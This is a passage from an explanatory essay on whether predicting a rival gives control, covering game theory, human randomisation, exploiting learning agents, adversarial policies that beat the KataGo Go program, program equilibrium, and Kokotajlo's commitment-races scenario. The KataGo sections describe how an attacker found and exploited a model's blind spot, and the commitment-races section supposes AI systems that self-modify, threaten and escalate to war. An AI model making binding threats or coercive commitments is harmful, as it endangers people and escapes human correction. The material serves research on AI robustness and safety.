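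Sotala's discussion of expertise suggests where there might be room for improvement. He cites a review by James Shanteau that found experts perform well in fields such as weather forecasting, chess and accounting, and badly in fields such as clinical psychology, parole decisions and intelligence analysis. People become good at predicting when they face similar cases repeatedly and quickly learn whether they were right. The atmosphere is chaotic, but weather forecasters get this feedback every day, whereas an intelligence analyst may wait years to find out what a foreign government was planning.

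Most fields where experts do badly involve predicting people. This could mean people are inherently hard to predict, in which case a machine would struggle too. But if the main problem is slow and patchy feedback, an AI that talked to millions of people every day and could see how they responded would have an advantage over psychologists, who have never had that much feedback.

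## How a rival profits from a predictable opponent

A rival's gain from predicting someone depends on the game they are playing. It can gain the most in zero-sum games, where whatever one side wins, the other loses. The claim that being predictable means losing control is most convincing in these games.

### Matching pennies

In a game of matching pennies, the rival wins one unit from Tom if their coins show the same side and loses one unit to him if they differ. If the rival guesses Tom's move correctly with frequency q, it wins q units and loses 1 − q units per round on average, for a net gain of 2q − 1. The rival gains nothing at 50% accuracy, 0.2 units a round at 60%, and 1 unit a round at 100%.

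An edge of 0.2 will almost certainly bankrupt Tom if he can't change his habits or stop playing. Suppose each player starts with 20 units and they play until one of them has all 40. The odds that the rival wins everything are q/(1 − q) raised to the power of 20, which is about 3,300 to 1 for 60% accuracy. Even a slight advantage in guessing is enough if the players start with more units. With 53% accuracy, the odds are only 11 to 1 when each player starts with 20 units, but about 165,000 to 1 when each starts with 100.

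Suppose Tom plays heads with probability p, independently each round, and the rival knows p but nothing else. The rival does best by always betting on the more likely side, which gains it |2p − 1| units a round on average. It gains 0.4 units a round if Tom plays heads 70% of the time, but nothing if he plays heads half the time, even though it knows exactly how he chooses.

A rival can gain more from knowing Tom's move than from knowing only his probabilities. If the rival uses a hidden camera to see Tom's coin before choosing, it gains a full unit every round, whatever p is. Tom can also lose every round while playing heads exactly half the time, if he simply alternates between heads and tails. To be safe, he has to split his moves evenly, avoid patterns and keep each move hidden until both players have chosen. Tossing a fair coin in private meets all these conditions, so being unpredictable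 doesn't require intelligence.

### Why randomising protects, and how much

In 1928 John von Neumann proved the minimax theorem, which shows that randomising offers similar protection in every zero-sum game with two players and a finite number of moves. Each of these games has a value, v. One player has a mixed strategy (a way of choosing among moves at random with fixed probabilities) that earns at least v on average whatever the opponent does. The opponent has a mixed strategy that loses at most v on average whatever the first player does. In matching pennies, v is zero.

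The guarantee covers every possible reply, even from an opponent who knows the probabilities. A player could therefore publish her mixed strategy without losing more than the value of the game. A superintelligent opponent would do no better against it than a good human player, unless it could predict how the coin would land.

But the value of the game may itself be a poor result. Suppose a raider attacks one of two towns each day, and a general has only enough soldiers to guard one. The large town loses 3 units of grain if it is attacked while unguarded, and the small town loses 1. The general does best to choose at random each day, with a three-in-four chance of guarding the large town. An attack on the large town then succeeds a quarter of the time and an attack on the small town succeeds three-quarters of the time, so the general loses an average of 0.75 units a day whichever town the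 raider attacks.

If the raider could foresee where the soldiers would be, the general would do best to always guard the large town and lose 1 unit a day from the small one. Being unpredictable therefore saves her 0.25 units a day. She still loses 0.75 units a day because she has two towns and only one garrison. With a second garrison she would lose nothing, even if the raider knew all her plans.

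Players don't need to randomise in some games, such as noughts and crosses, chess and Go. They take turns and can see the whole board, so there is a best strategy that involves no chance. A perfect player of noughts and crosses could hand her opponent a list of all her replies and still never lose. A rival can profit from predicting a player in these games only if that player makes mistakes.

Randomising also fails if a player uses a pseudorandom number generator and the rival can work out its secret starting number. Each coin toss the rival sees rules out about half of the remaining possibilities, so about 20 tosses are usually enough to find the right starting number among a million. Good modern generators have too many possible starting numbers for any rival to search, but people don't always use them.

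Readers of Schneier on Security (2015) discuss the game-show contestant Michael Larson, who noticed that the lights on the board moved in a few fixed patterns and memorised them. He then went 45 spins without hitting a losing square. A random spin had about a one in six chance of hitting one, so luck alone would produce a run like that about 3 times in 10,000.

### How badly people randomise

Few people make decisions by tossing a coin, and people are bad at imitating coin tosses. In 1937, an American radio series invited listeners to receive random sequences by telepathy. Poundstone recounts in *You Don't Need ESP to Predict Behavior* that the psychologist Louis Goodfellow found he could predict their guesses. When he asked people to invent a sequence of five coin tosses, 78% began with heads. The radio audience guessed heads, heads, tails, heads, tails almost 30 times as often as five tails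 in a row, although a fair coin produces both equally often.

A rival who knew only Goodfellow's figure could bet that a stranger's first move would be heads and gain 0.56 units on average. Facts about groups are enough to make money from someone who tries to be random the way most people do, though they do little to help AI models predict a particular person's unusual opinions.

Even a crude program can predict someone's next move well from a record of their earlier moves. In *PHYS771 Lecture 18*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes a small program he wrote for a class at Berkeley. People typed "f" or "d" as randomly as they could, and the program predicted the next key correctly 70% to 80% of the time. In matching pennies, a rival with that accuracy would gain an average of 0.4 to 0.6 units a round. Aaronson couldn't beat the program, although he knew exactly how it worked.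 Against one student, who said he "just used his free will", it did no better than chance.

People seem to be much worse than programs at spotting these patterns. Eliaz and Rubinstein (2009), in *Edgar Allan Poe's riddle*, had 55 pairs of students play 24 rounds of matching pennies for money. The title refers to a schoolboy in one of Poe's stories who wins all the marbles in his school at a guessing game by judging how cunning each opponent is. The guessers won about 53% of rounds. When neutral labels replaced the roles and moves, the player in the guesser's position won 51%, which is indistinguishable from chance. Players with money at stake may have tried harder to be random than Aaronson's typists did, so the gap between 53% and 70% may not come entirely from the program's greater skill.

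The best-known program of this kind was a machine that Claude Shannon described in a 1953 memo, "A Mind-Reading (?) Machine", which Boing Boing's *can you beat this mind reading machine invented in 1953* (2023) quotes at length. The machine sorts the game into eight situations, according to whether the player won or lost each of the last two rounds and whether he switched sides between them. For each situation, it records whether he switched or stayed the last two times it came up. If he did the same thing both times, the machine predicts that he will do it again. Otherwise it chooses at random.

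For example, Tom might lose a round, switch to tails and lose again. If he switched sides the last two times this happened, the machine predicts that he will switch back to heads.

Shannon's machine was a simplified version of one his colleague David Hagelbarger had built at Bell Labs, with about half as many relays (the electrical switches that served as its memory). The smaller machine beat the larger one by about 55 to 45 over several thousand games. Breazu, Volovici and colleagues (2020) simulated the match in *On Hagelbarger's and Shannon's matching pennies playing machines* and got nearly the same result, an average of 55.8 to 44.2 over ten games of 100 rounds. They report that machines like these usually beat people, but don't give a hit rate. The match is weak evidence against ranking agents by capacity, since the machine with less memory exploited the one with more.

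In a passage of the memo that LiteratePrograms' *Mind reading machine (AWK)* reproduces, Shannon remarked that his machine was closer to Poe's method of play than to von Neumann's. A player who follows von Neumann and tosses a coin only breaks even on average, even against an opponent who plays heads every time. She can win by betting on patterns, as Poe suggested, but then her own bets form a pattern that an opponent can exploit.

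A player who tries to exploit a rival can become predictable too. Someone who kept track of the memory in Shannon's machine could beat it badly. Whenever it had seen her do the same thing twice in a situation, she would know it was about to predict the same choice again, and she would win by doing the opposite. The next time that situation came up, the machine would choose at random and she would win half the time. She would repeat her last choice in that round, which would make the machine's next move there predictable again. Alternating between certain wins and even chances, she would win 75% of rounds.

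### Exploiting someone who learns

A player who keeps losing will probably change how she plays, and economists and computer scientists have studied whether learning from experience protects her. They often measure this by regret, which is how much more she would have earned by playing the best single move in every round. A no-regret learner follows a rule that makes her average regret per round shrink towards zero.

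In matching pennies, a rule like this protects the learner well. Whatever the rival does, at least one of always playing heads and always playing tails would have broken even or better, so a learner with almost no regret almost breaks even. In a matching-pennies example from *Noise Shapes the Surplus* (2026), the surplus from playing strategically against such a learner stays on the order of √T over T rounds. For 10,000 rounds, that is on the order of 100 units in total, or 0.01 a round.

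Learners are more vulnerable in games that aren't purely zero-sum. In *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) show that, under mild conditions, a strategic player can always get at least her Stackelberg payoff against a learner. This is what she could get by announcing her strategy in advance and letting the other side respond. She can't get more if the learner has only two moves, but she sometimes can if it has three or more and uses a mean-based rule, which favours whichever move would have earned the most so far.

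In a small game of the kind they study, Rosa chooses red or blue each day, and Leo chooses A, B or C. Leo always picks the letter that would have earned him the most so far, and Rosa knows he does this.

| | Leo plays A | Leo plays B | Leo plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosa plays red | Rosa 0, Leo 0.1 | Rosa −2, Leo −1 | Rosa −2, Leo 0 |
| Rosa plays blue | Rosa 0, Leo −1 | Rosa −2, Leo 1 | Rosa 2, Leo 0 |

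If Rosa had to announce a fixed mixture of red and blue, she couldn't average more than zero. Instead, she plays red for 100 days. Leo settles on A, which earns him 10 units in total, while B would have lost him 100. Then she switches to blue. Leo stays with A for about 10 days, until he has lost his 10 units, and then moves to C. B would now earn him 1 unit a day, but he avoids it until the very end because of its losses on the red days. Rosa collects 2 units a day for about 90 days.

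Leo's rule still meets its own standard, because playing any single letter on all 200 days would have earned him no more than zero. But he would have gained about 90 units if he had played B every time he played C. This kind of regret is called swap regret, and some learning rules also make it shrink towards zero. Deng and colleagues show that a strategic player can't get more than her Stackelberg payoff from a learner who uses such a rule.

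Sellers can exploit buyers in much the same way. *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) studies a seller who offers one item every round to a buyer whose valuation keeps changing. Suppose the item is worth $4 to him on half of the days and $12 on the others, and the seller can't tell which. Her best fixed price is $12, which sells on half of the days and earns her an average of $6 a day. But if the buyer chooses his bids by a standard mean-based rule, she can get arbitrarily close to $8 a day, the item's average value to him. Roughly, she lets certain bids win cheaply at first, then charges more for them while their past results still lead him to choose them.

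The same paper gives the buyer a different no-regret rule that limits the seller to roughly the $6 she could have earned from a fixed price. The buyer doesn't have to hide this rule or be more intelligent than the seller, because knowing a rule helps the seller only if the rule has a weakness.

A rival who knows about a weakness may also find it hard to exploit it fully. *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* (2025) shows that computing the best strategy against a learner can be infeasible, and *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) also finds hard cases. A player can predict how a learner will respond to any given sequence of moves and still struggle to steer it, because there are far too many sequences to try.

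### How a weak player beat superhuman Go programs

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues show how far someone can get by finding a single weakness. They trained a program solely to beat KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public at the time.

Go programs normally learn by playing against themselves, and when they look ahead, they choose the opponent's moves the same way they choose their own. The attacking program instead trained against a frozen copy of KataGo. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's own neural network to predict KataGo's moves, while KataGo had no model of the attacker.

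The first attack tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without looking ahead. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing until it was safe, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

The researchers trained a second attacker against the repaired version. It gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones whose danger KataGo fails to detect. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the whole ring. This attacker won 97.3% of games against a setting of KataGo that was much stronger than the best human players. When KataGo examined 10 million positions before each move, which takes over an hour on good home equipment, the attacker still won 72% of games.

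Yet human amateurs can beat the attacker, even though the attacker beats KataGo and KataGo beats professionals. The attacker's ability to exploit KataGo is therefore almost no evidence of its general skill at Go.

The attacking program didn't need to predict KataGo very accurately. In most of its games, it modeled KataGo as playing without looking ahead, which was wrong. Replacing this model with an exact simulation of KataGo brought no improvement in the cases the researchers were able to test. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the program's games and then used the same trick without help from any program. He relied mainly on KataGo's misjudgment of rings of stones, and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He even won after giving it a nine-stone head start.

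KataGo's developers have tried to repair the flaw by training the program on ring positions. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports the figures for the later repairs.

| Version of KataGo | Attack | Positions KataGo examines per move | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ring attack | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| Original | Ring attack | 10 million | 72% |
| Repaired, May 2023 | Same attack | 32 | 0 of 50 |
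| Repaired, May 2023 | Attacker trained further | 4,096 | 47% |
| Repaired, May 2023 | Attacker trained further | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| Repaired, December 2023 | Attacker trained again | 4,096 | 65% |
| Repaired, May 2024 | Attacker trained again | 65,536 | 56% |

Each repair worked against the attack the developers knew about, but training the attacker further produced a new variant that succeeded. The repairs still helped, because later attackers won less often than the original and needed more training for each gain. With enough practice, KataGo might have become impractical to exploit, but it hadn't by mid-2024.

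Similar weaknesses turn up in other games. A player's exploitability is how much more the best possible opponent wins against that player than it would if both sides played perfectly. In matching pennies, this is the |2p − 1| that Tom loses to a rival who knows his habits. In *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026), a study of a card game, programs that were closely matched against each other were 28 points apart against an opponent trained to exploit them, although the researchers ran this test only once for each program. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that an exploiter eventually beat the players produced by every training method it compared.

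Someone who believes that more intelligent agents exploit less intelligent ones can reply that these contests were unfair, because the attackers could practise as long as they liked against a copy of KataGo that never learned from its defeats. Training the ring attacker would have taken a single graphics chip 2,223 days, or about six years, but the researchers ran many chips at once. A person would soon notice that she kept losing the same way, and nobody can copy her to practise against.

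This is a good reply for people, but it weakens the argument that intelligence brings control, because it makes an agent's vulnerability depend on whether rivals can copy the agent, test it and rely on it not to change. A very intelligent system that anyone can download could be more vulnerable than a person of ordinary intelligence.

### A crowd against a central predictor

In all of these games, the predictable side is a single player. Members of a group may also need to coordinate with each other while an opponent tries to predict them. Brinkmann, Cebrian and Pescetelli (2023), in *Adversarial Dynamics in Centralized Versus Decentralized Intelligent Systems*, simulated this with protesters and police in mind. They placed 40 learning agents on a network. Each agent repeatedly chose one of four colours and earned a point if none of its neighbours had chosen the same one. A predictor earned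 a point for every colour it guessed correctly, and each side lost a point whenever the other gained one.

The researchers compared three kinds of predictor. The first gave each agent its own model, which learned only from that agent. The second used copies of a single model, which learned from all the agents but saw only one agent and its neighbours when making a guess. The third was a global model that saw the whole network at once. As a control, they tested a predictor that guessed at random.

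| Predictor | Colours guessed correctly | Agents that coordinated with their neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Random guesses | 25% | 85% |
| Separate model for each agent | 40% | 58% |
| Copies of one shared model | 24% | 65% |
| One global model | 46% | 69% |

The shared model's predictions of the agents ended up no better than chance. The agents used colour sequences that looked almost random but still let them coordinate much better than truly random agents, who would have managed 42%. Brinkmann and colleagues take this as evidence that decentralised groups can overcome a central predictor.

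Coordination fell from 85% to 65%, even though the predictor couldn't predict anything by the end. The agents lost coordination by staying unpredictable, so the predictor did a lot of damage just because it would have exploited any pattern. Accuracy was also a poor guide to the damage, since the global model predicted best but disrupted coordination less than the others.

The result may not carry over to real crowds. The agents were small neural networks that couldn't talk to each other or make secret plans, and Brinkmann and colleagues warn that the results depend on the settings they chose. When the agents and predictors learned faster, for instance, the differences in predictability between the three conditions disappeared. But real crowds can face the same conflict as the agents. Tom can protect himself by tossing a coin because he plays alone, whereas protesters who each tossed a coin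 to decide where to meet would confuse the police but fail to find each other.

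## When being predictable is an advantage

Rivals often share some interests. Two countries on the edge of war may both prefer almost any settlement to fighting, and a buyer and a seller who disagree about the price both want the sale. In contests like these, the side that can predict the other sometimes does worse.

### Playing Chicken against a predictor

In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other. Each wants the other to swerve, and if neither does, they crash.

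| | Quinn swerves | Quinn drives straight |
|---|---|---|
| Petra swerves | Petra 3, Quinn 3 | Petra 2, Quinn 4 |
| Petra drives straight | Petra 4, Quinn 2 | Petra 1, Quinn 1 |

Suppose Petra can foresee Quinn's move, and Quinn knows she can. If he swerves, she will drive straight, and he will get 2. If he drives straight, she will swerve, because 2 is better than the 1 she would get from a crash, and he will get 4. So he drives straight, and Petra gets half as much as he does even though she predicted his move perfectly.

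The political scientist Steven Brams called this the paradox of omniscience in *Superior Beings* (1983), which uses game theory to examine how an all-knowing being would fare against ordinary people. There are 78 distinct games in which two players have two moves each and can rank all four outcomes without ties. According to the chapter *The Paradox of Omniscience and the Theory of Moves*, six of these games, including Chicken, give the predicted player his best outcome and the predictor a worse one. Such games are rare, but Chicken resembles some of the most dangerous standoffs, where each side would rather back down than fight.

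By Dennett's definition, Quinn controls Petra. He can make her swerve or drive straight by doing the opposite himself. He can do this only because she foresees his move and responds sensibly.

Her foresight doesn't have to be perfect. If she is right with probability p, Quinn can expect 4p + (1 − p) points from driving straight and 2p + 3(1 − p) from swerving. Driving straight is better whenever p is above 50%. But if each of them lost 10 points in a crash instead of earning 1, driving straight would be better only if she were right at least 87% of the time. Anyone who relied on a rival's foresight in a nuclear crisis would need to be extremely confident in it.

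Quinn also has to know that Petra can predict him. If neither driver could predict the other, then in the equilibrium where both behave alike, each would swerve half the time and average 2.5 points. If Petra could secretly foresee his moves, she would get 4 when he swerved and 2 when he didn't, for an average of 3, which is half a point more than she would get without foresight. Once he finds out, she gets only 2, half a point less than she would get without it.

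Finally, Petra has to respond to his move instead of committing herself first. If she throws her steering wheel out of the window while he can still swerve, and he sees her do it, he has to swerve and she gets 4. Throwing out the wheel takes no foresight, although a defender of the argument from prediction might say, perhaps rightly, that a truly intelligent predictor would do it.

### The Cuban missile crisis

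In *Stabilizing Unstable Outcomes in Prediction Games*, Brams and Kilgour (2017) argue that foresight helped the United States against the Soviet Union in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. They argue that the crisis was a different game from Chicken, the game people often use to describe it.

In Brams and Kilgour's model, the United States chooses between a naval blockade and an air strike, and the Soviet Union chooses whether to withdraw its missiles from Cuba. If the game were Chicken, the Americans would rather accept the missiles than bomb them. The Soviets could then keep the missiles, expecting the Americans to foresee this and hold back. But Brams and Kilgour think the Americans preferred bombing the missiles to leaving them there. They cite Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and adviser, who said that the United States would remove the bases if the Soviets didn't.

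With those preferences, if the Soviets keep the missiles and the Americans have predicted it, the Americans launch an air strike. On a scale from 1 (worst) to 4 (best), the Soviets have an expected payoff of 4 − 3p from keeping the missiles and 2 + p from withdrawing them, where p is the chance that the Americans predict correctly. Withdrawing is better for the Soviets once p exceeds 50%.

This account is plausible, but Brams and Kilgour chose the preferences knowing how the crisis ended. Their model also treats the two decisions as independent, although the Soviets had already seen the blockade when they agreed to withdraw. The Soviets also won concessions, including an American promise not to invade Cuba. The comparison with Chicken is still useful because the predictor's foresight is the same in both games. Being predictable helps the Soviets if the Americans would back down when defied,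 and hurts them if the Americans would bomb.

### Gaining by giving up options

Quinn benefits because Petra is certain he will drive straight. People can also create that certainty in rivals who are bad at prediction by making a commitment, which means visibly binding themselves in advance. The economist Thomas Schelling made this idea famous in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, he quotes the book's claim that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself".

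Suppose a seller would accept any price above $200,000 for her house, and a buyer would pay up to $240,000. Each knows that the other would give way rather than lose the sale, so the final price is hard to predict. The buyer then signs a contract to pay a third person $50,000 if he buys the house for more than $205,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $255,000, which is more than the house is worth to him. If the seller sees the contract and believes it, the best she can do is sell for $205,000. By removing his own options and making himself predictable, the buyer gets the house for $35,000 less than the most he would have paid.

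Economists call a similar effect Stackelberg leadership, after Heinrich von Stackelberg, who studied markets in which one firm moves first. For example, two farms might sell apples at a market where the price of a crate is $12 minus $1 for every crate they bring in total. If neither farm knows the other's plans, each does best by bringing four crates. The price is then $4, and each farm earns $16.

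Now suppose one farm commits to bringing six crates, and the other finds out before it decides. The second farm then earns the most by bringing three. The price falls to $3, so the first farm earns $18 and the second earns $9. The second farm earns $7 less than before, despite having better information, because the first farm knows that it will respond. It would earn more if it could credibly refuse to look.

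The leader has to be unable to change its plan, so that the other farm can rely on it. Once the other farm has settled on three crates, the leader would prefer to bring five, which would earn it $20. If the other farm expected this, it would bring more than three crates, and the leader's advantage would shrink.

Commitment doesn't help in matching pennies, where a player who announces heads loses. The farms are also rivals, but both want to avoid flooding the market, so the second farm produces less to leave room for the first.

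### Agents that keep their word

The philosopher Derek Parfit described a traveller stranded in the desert. A driver offers to take her to town if she will pay him when they arrive. Once she is safe, she will have no selfish reason to pay. The driver can tell whether she would pay and will leave her there if she wouldn't, so she is better off being someone who keeps her word.

Suppose the rescue is worth $10,000 to her, the fare is $100, and the driver judges people correctly 90% of the time. She expects 0.9 × $9,900 = $8,910 if she would pay, but only 0.1 × $10,000 = $1,000 if she would cheat. Hiding her intentions, which protects a player in matching pennies, wouldn't help her if the driver refused to take anyone whose intentions he couldn't predict.

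These figures depend on the driver's skill. If he predicted no better than a coin toss, cheats would do slightly better than honest travellers. A traveller would do best by looking honest and then not paying, so transparency benefits honest people only when honesty is hard to fake.

Newcomb's problem raises a similar question. In the version in Gizmodo's *Why an omniscient foe will always lose a game of chicken*, one box contains $1,000, and another contains either $1 million or nothing. A person can take both boxes or only the second. A predictor has put the million in the second box only if it predicted that the person would take only that box. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, people who take one box average $900,000 and people who take both average $101,000.

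Many philosophers would still take both boxes. The predictor has already filled the second box or left it empty, so taking both gives the chooser $1,000 more either way. But even someone who accepts that argument can agree that the chooser would have been better off if, before the predictor looked at her, she had become a person who takes only one box.

Brams and Kilgour describe more ordinary games with the same conflict. One fits a supplier who chooses between good and cheap materials and a buyer who chooses whether to inspect them.

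| | Buyer doesn't inspect | Buyer inspects |
|---|---|---|
| Good materials | Supplier 3, buyer 4 | Supplier 1, buyer 2 |
| Cheap materials | Supplier 4, buyer 1 | Supplier 2, buyer 3 |

The supplier earns one point more from cheap materials than from good ones, whether or not the buyer inspects. Without prediction, he uses cheap materials and she inspects, so he gets 2 points and she gets 3. If she predicts his choice correctly with probability p, he can expect 1 + 2p from good materials and 4 − 2p from cheap ones, so good materials are better for him when p is above 75%. If she is right 90% of the time, he averages 2.8 and she averages 3.8, so both do better than they would without prediction.

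This result assumes that the supplier chooses by expected payoff, as Brams and Kilgour stipulate. A supplier who would take both of Newcomb's boxes might use cheap materials anyway, reasoning that the buyer has already made her prediction. She would probably foresee that too, and his payoff would again be about 2.

### Programs that read each other's code

A computer program can read another program's code, whereas people can rarely inspect each other's intentions. This makes it possible to use the prisoner's dilemma to work out exactly how transparency leads to cooperation. In this game, each of two players chooses to cooperate or defect. They get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 point each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Defecting earns a player one point more whatever the other does, so two players who meet only once and can't see each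 other's plans will both defect.

In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) has the players submit programs that can read each other before choosing. One such program cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, both programs cooperate and each player gets 2. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1. Neither can gain by switching, so they cooperate even though they play only once.

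This arrangement is fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding an irrelevant comment to one program's code would make the two versions defect against each other.

Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, replace matching with proof. Their program FairBot searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects if it doesn't. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, although it may seem that each would wait forever for the other.

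1. Let M be the statement "both FairBots cooperate", and suppose a proof of M exists.
2. Each FairBot could then find a proof that the other cooperates, so both would cooperate and M would be true.
3. This follows from the programs' code, so ordinary arithmetic can prove the statement "if M is provable, then M is true".
4. A result called Löb's theorem says that whenever arithmetic can prove a statement of that form, it can also prove M itself. So a proof of M does exist, both programs find it, and both cooperate.

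The argument isn't circular, because step 1 shows only what would happen if there were a proof, and Löb's theorem then shows that there is one. No similar argument works for defection, because FairBot looks only for proofs of cooperation and defects if it finds none.

Two FairBots will cooperate even if their code is in different languages. As long as arithmetic doesn't prove falsehoods, nobody can exploit FairBot by defecting while it cooperates. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) treats a pair of FairBots as an equilibrium, since a player who switched to a defecting program would get a payoff of 1 instead of 2.

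FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, which cooperates with everyone, even though it could safely defect and earn 3 points. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot. To cooperate, PrudentBot also needs a proof that the other program would defect against DefectBot, a program that always defects. CooperateBot fails this test, so PrudentBot defects against it. The table shows how many points each program in the left column earns against the others. CliqueBot is Barasz and colleagues' name for the program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself.

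| Program | CooperateBot | DefectBot | CliqueBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| DefectBot | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| CliqueBot | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

All five programs are completely open to inspection, but only CooperateBot ever gets 0. Other programs can exploit it because it will cooperate whatever they do. FairBot and PrudentBot gain from being readable because other programs can verify that cooperating is the only way to get cooperation from them.

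Each FairBot only has to predict whether the other will cooperate, and both predictions can be yes without contradiction. Wolpert's theorem that two devices can't always infer each other's answers therefore doesn't prevent this.

Searching for proofs can take a lot of computing, so researchers have also studied programs that simulate each other. If each program always ran the other to see what it would do, neither would finish. Caspar Oesterheld's program avoids this by cooperating without running a simulation some of the time, say 5%, and otherwise simulating its opponent and copying the result. When two such programs play each other, the chain of simulations ends after about 20 steps on average, and both cooperate. However, a program that always defects can exploit Oesterheld's 5% of the time. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* shows that programs of this general kind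 can't reach every outcome that Tennenholtz's can unless they share a source of random numbers.

Both methods require each side to know that the code it reads is the code the other side will run. A person can't offer that guarantee, and a company that shows a rival one program could secretly run another.

Transparency also doesn't guarantee a fair deal. Tennenholtz proves that programs can sustain any outcome that the players could reach by choosing independently, possibly at random, as long as no player gets less than the others could force on them. In the prisoner's dilemma, that minimum is 1. Petra's program could cooperate every time while Quinn's cooperates only 60% of the time. Both programs would defect if either player submitted anything else. Petra then averages 1.2 and Quinn averages 2.4. She has no reason to switch, since that would leave her with 1, even though a different pair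 of programs could give her more than 1.2.

### Races to commit

When several bargains are possible, each side wants to commit first. Suppose Petra and Quinn each write down how much of $10 they want, and both get nothing if the numbers total more than 10. If Quinn knows that Petra will foresee his number and respond to it, he can write 9, and she will write 1. But if she can bind herself to 9 before he chooses, and show him that she has, he will write 1. Her skill at prediction could help her, since she can work out in advance which demands he will accept.

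If they both bind themselves to 9 before learning what the other has done, they both get nothing. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, worries that advanced AI systems could do this on a much larger scale. He calls agents that choose only by expected consequences both "bullies" and "cowards", because they make threats when they expect the victim to give in, and they give in to threats they find credible. Each therefore wants to commit before it learns what the others have committed to. The order depends on how much each agent knows about the others when it commits, so an agent can move "first" even if it acts later by the clock.

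In one of his examples, two AIs modify themselves to resist and punish bullying, but they disagree slightly about what counts as a reasonable request. When they meet years later, their commitments force them into a war. Similarly, if they had $10 to divide, and one rejected anything below $5 while the other rejected anything below $6, no split would satisfy both.

One objection is that an intelligent agent would see the danger and commit more carefully. Kokotajlo replies that careful thought takes time, and agents are under pressure to commit before they have done it. He also thinks AIs could make much more binding commitments than people, because they could alter their own code. He isn't certain that the problem is serious. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) proposed a solution, but its author soon reported a potentially fatal flaw. The author still hopes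 the method could stop small disagreements between commitments from escalating.

Someone who won't give in to threats is better off if rivals can predict that. Suppose Max threatens to cause Vic $100 of damage unless Vic pays him $40, and carrying out the threat would cost Max $10. If Max foresees that Vic will pay, he can make $40 by threatening him. If he foresees that Vic will refuse whatever happens, he has no reason to make the threat, because it would earn him nothing and he would lose $10 by carrying it out.

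This defence fails if Max has already bound himself to punish refusals, or if Vic would lose his nerve when threatened. Max also gains from being a good judge of character, since he can choose victims who will pay and leave the others alone. So one-sided prediction does help people who make threats, but only against people who predictably give in.

### When predictability costs and when it pays

Being predictable helps a player if the rival's best response to the move it foresees is better for her than what it would do if it had to guess, and hurts her if that response is worse. In a zero-sum game, the rival's best response is always the one that hurts her most, so letting it foresee her next move never helps. When their interests partly coincide, the response can help both players, as when the buyer skips the inspection, or only the predictable one, as when Petra swerves.

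Revealing a policy is also safer than revealing a move. Suppose a player can choose any policy, including a random one, and prove to a rival that she will follow it. She can pick the policy she would have used in equilibrium. The rival's equilibrium response would still be its best one, so she would do at least as well as before, unless the rival has other equally good responses and chooses one that is worse for her. The general with two towns to guard, for example, could safely publish her probabilities but not her plan for tomorrow.

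The guarantee applies only to a policy she chose with her rival in mind. Leo didn't choose his learning rule so that Rosa could see it, and KataGo's developers didn't mean to give it a weakness involving rings of stones. A house seller might want buyers to predict that she will honour a signed contract, but not to predict the lowest price she would accept.

For the joined argument, this means that predicting a rival without being predictable in return isn't always a decisive advantage. But the exceptions may not help people much against a machine that predicts them very well. Much of people's predictability comes from habits they didn't choose in order to influence anyone. They also find it hard to prove that they will stick to a policy, and if the machine can commit first, they may have to respond to its choice.

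## From predicting people to steering them

A machine that commits first can still only present people with a choice. To control what they choose, it needs a prediction of how they would respond to each action it might take, which a forecast of their behaviour doesn't provide.

### What a forecast leaves out

Suppose a charity has records on 200 people, half of whom are regular donors. The regulars give 80% of the time and the others 10%, whether or not they get a phone call. The staff prefer to call people who seem likely to give, so last year they called 90 regulars and 10 others. Of the 100 people they called, 73 gave, compared with 17 of the 100 they didn't call.

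Someone with only the call records could make useful forecasts, predicting a 73% chance of a donation from anyone the staff called and 17% from anyone they didn't. These forecasts would stay well calibrated as long as the staff kept choosing whom to call in the same way. But if the charity concluded that calls work and called everybody, it would still get 90 donations.

Forecasting needs only correlations, such as the one between calls and donations, but steering requires knowing what would happen under each possible action. The charity could learn this by calling a randomly chosen group of people and comparing their donations with those of the people it didn't call.

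Even when calls work, a forecast can lead the charity to call the wrong person. Suppose Nora gives 90% of the time whether or not anyone calls her, while a call raises Omar's chance of giving from 10% to 30%. Ranking people by how likely they are to give puts Nora first, but calling her achieves nothing. The charity should call Omar instead, which also requires having his phone number.

### Why a controller needs a model

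Samuel Ratnam's argument that prediction leads to control draws on the Good Regulator Theorem, which Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published in 1970. Roughly, they proved that the simplest regulator that keeps an outcome as steady as possible makes one definite response to each state of the system it regulates. They counted this list of responses as a model of the system.

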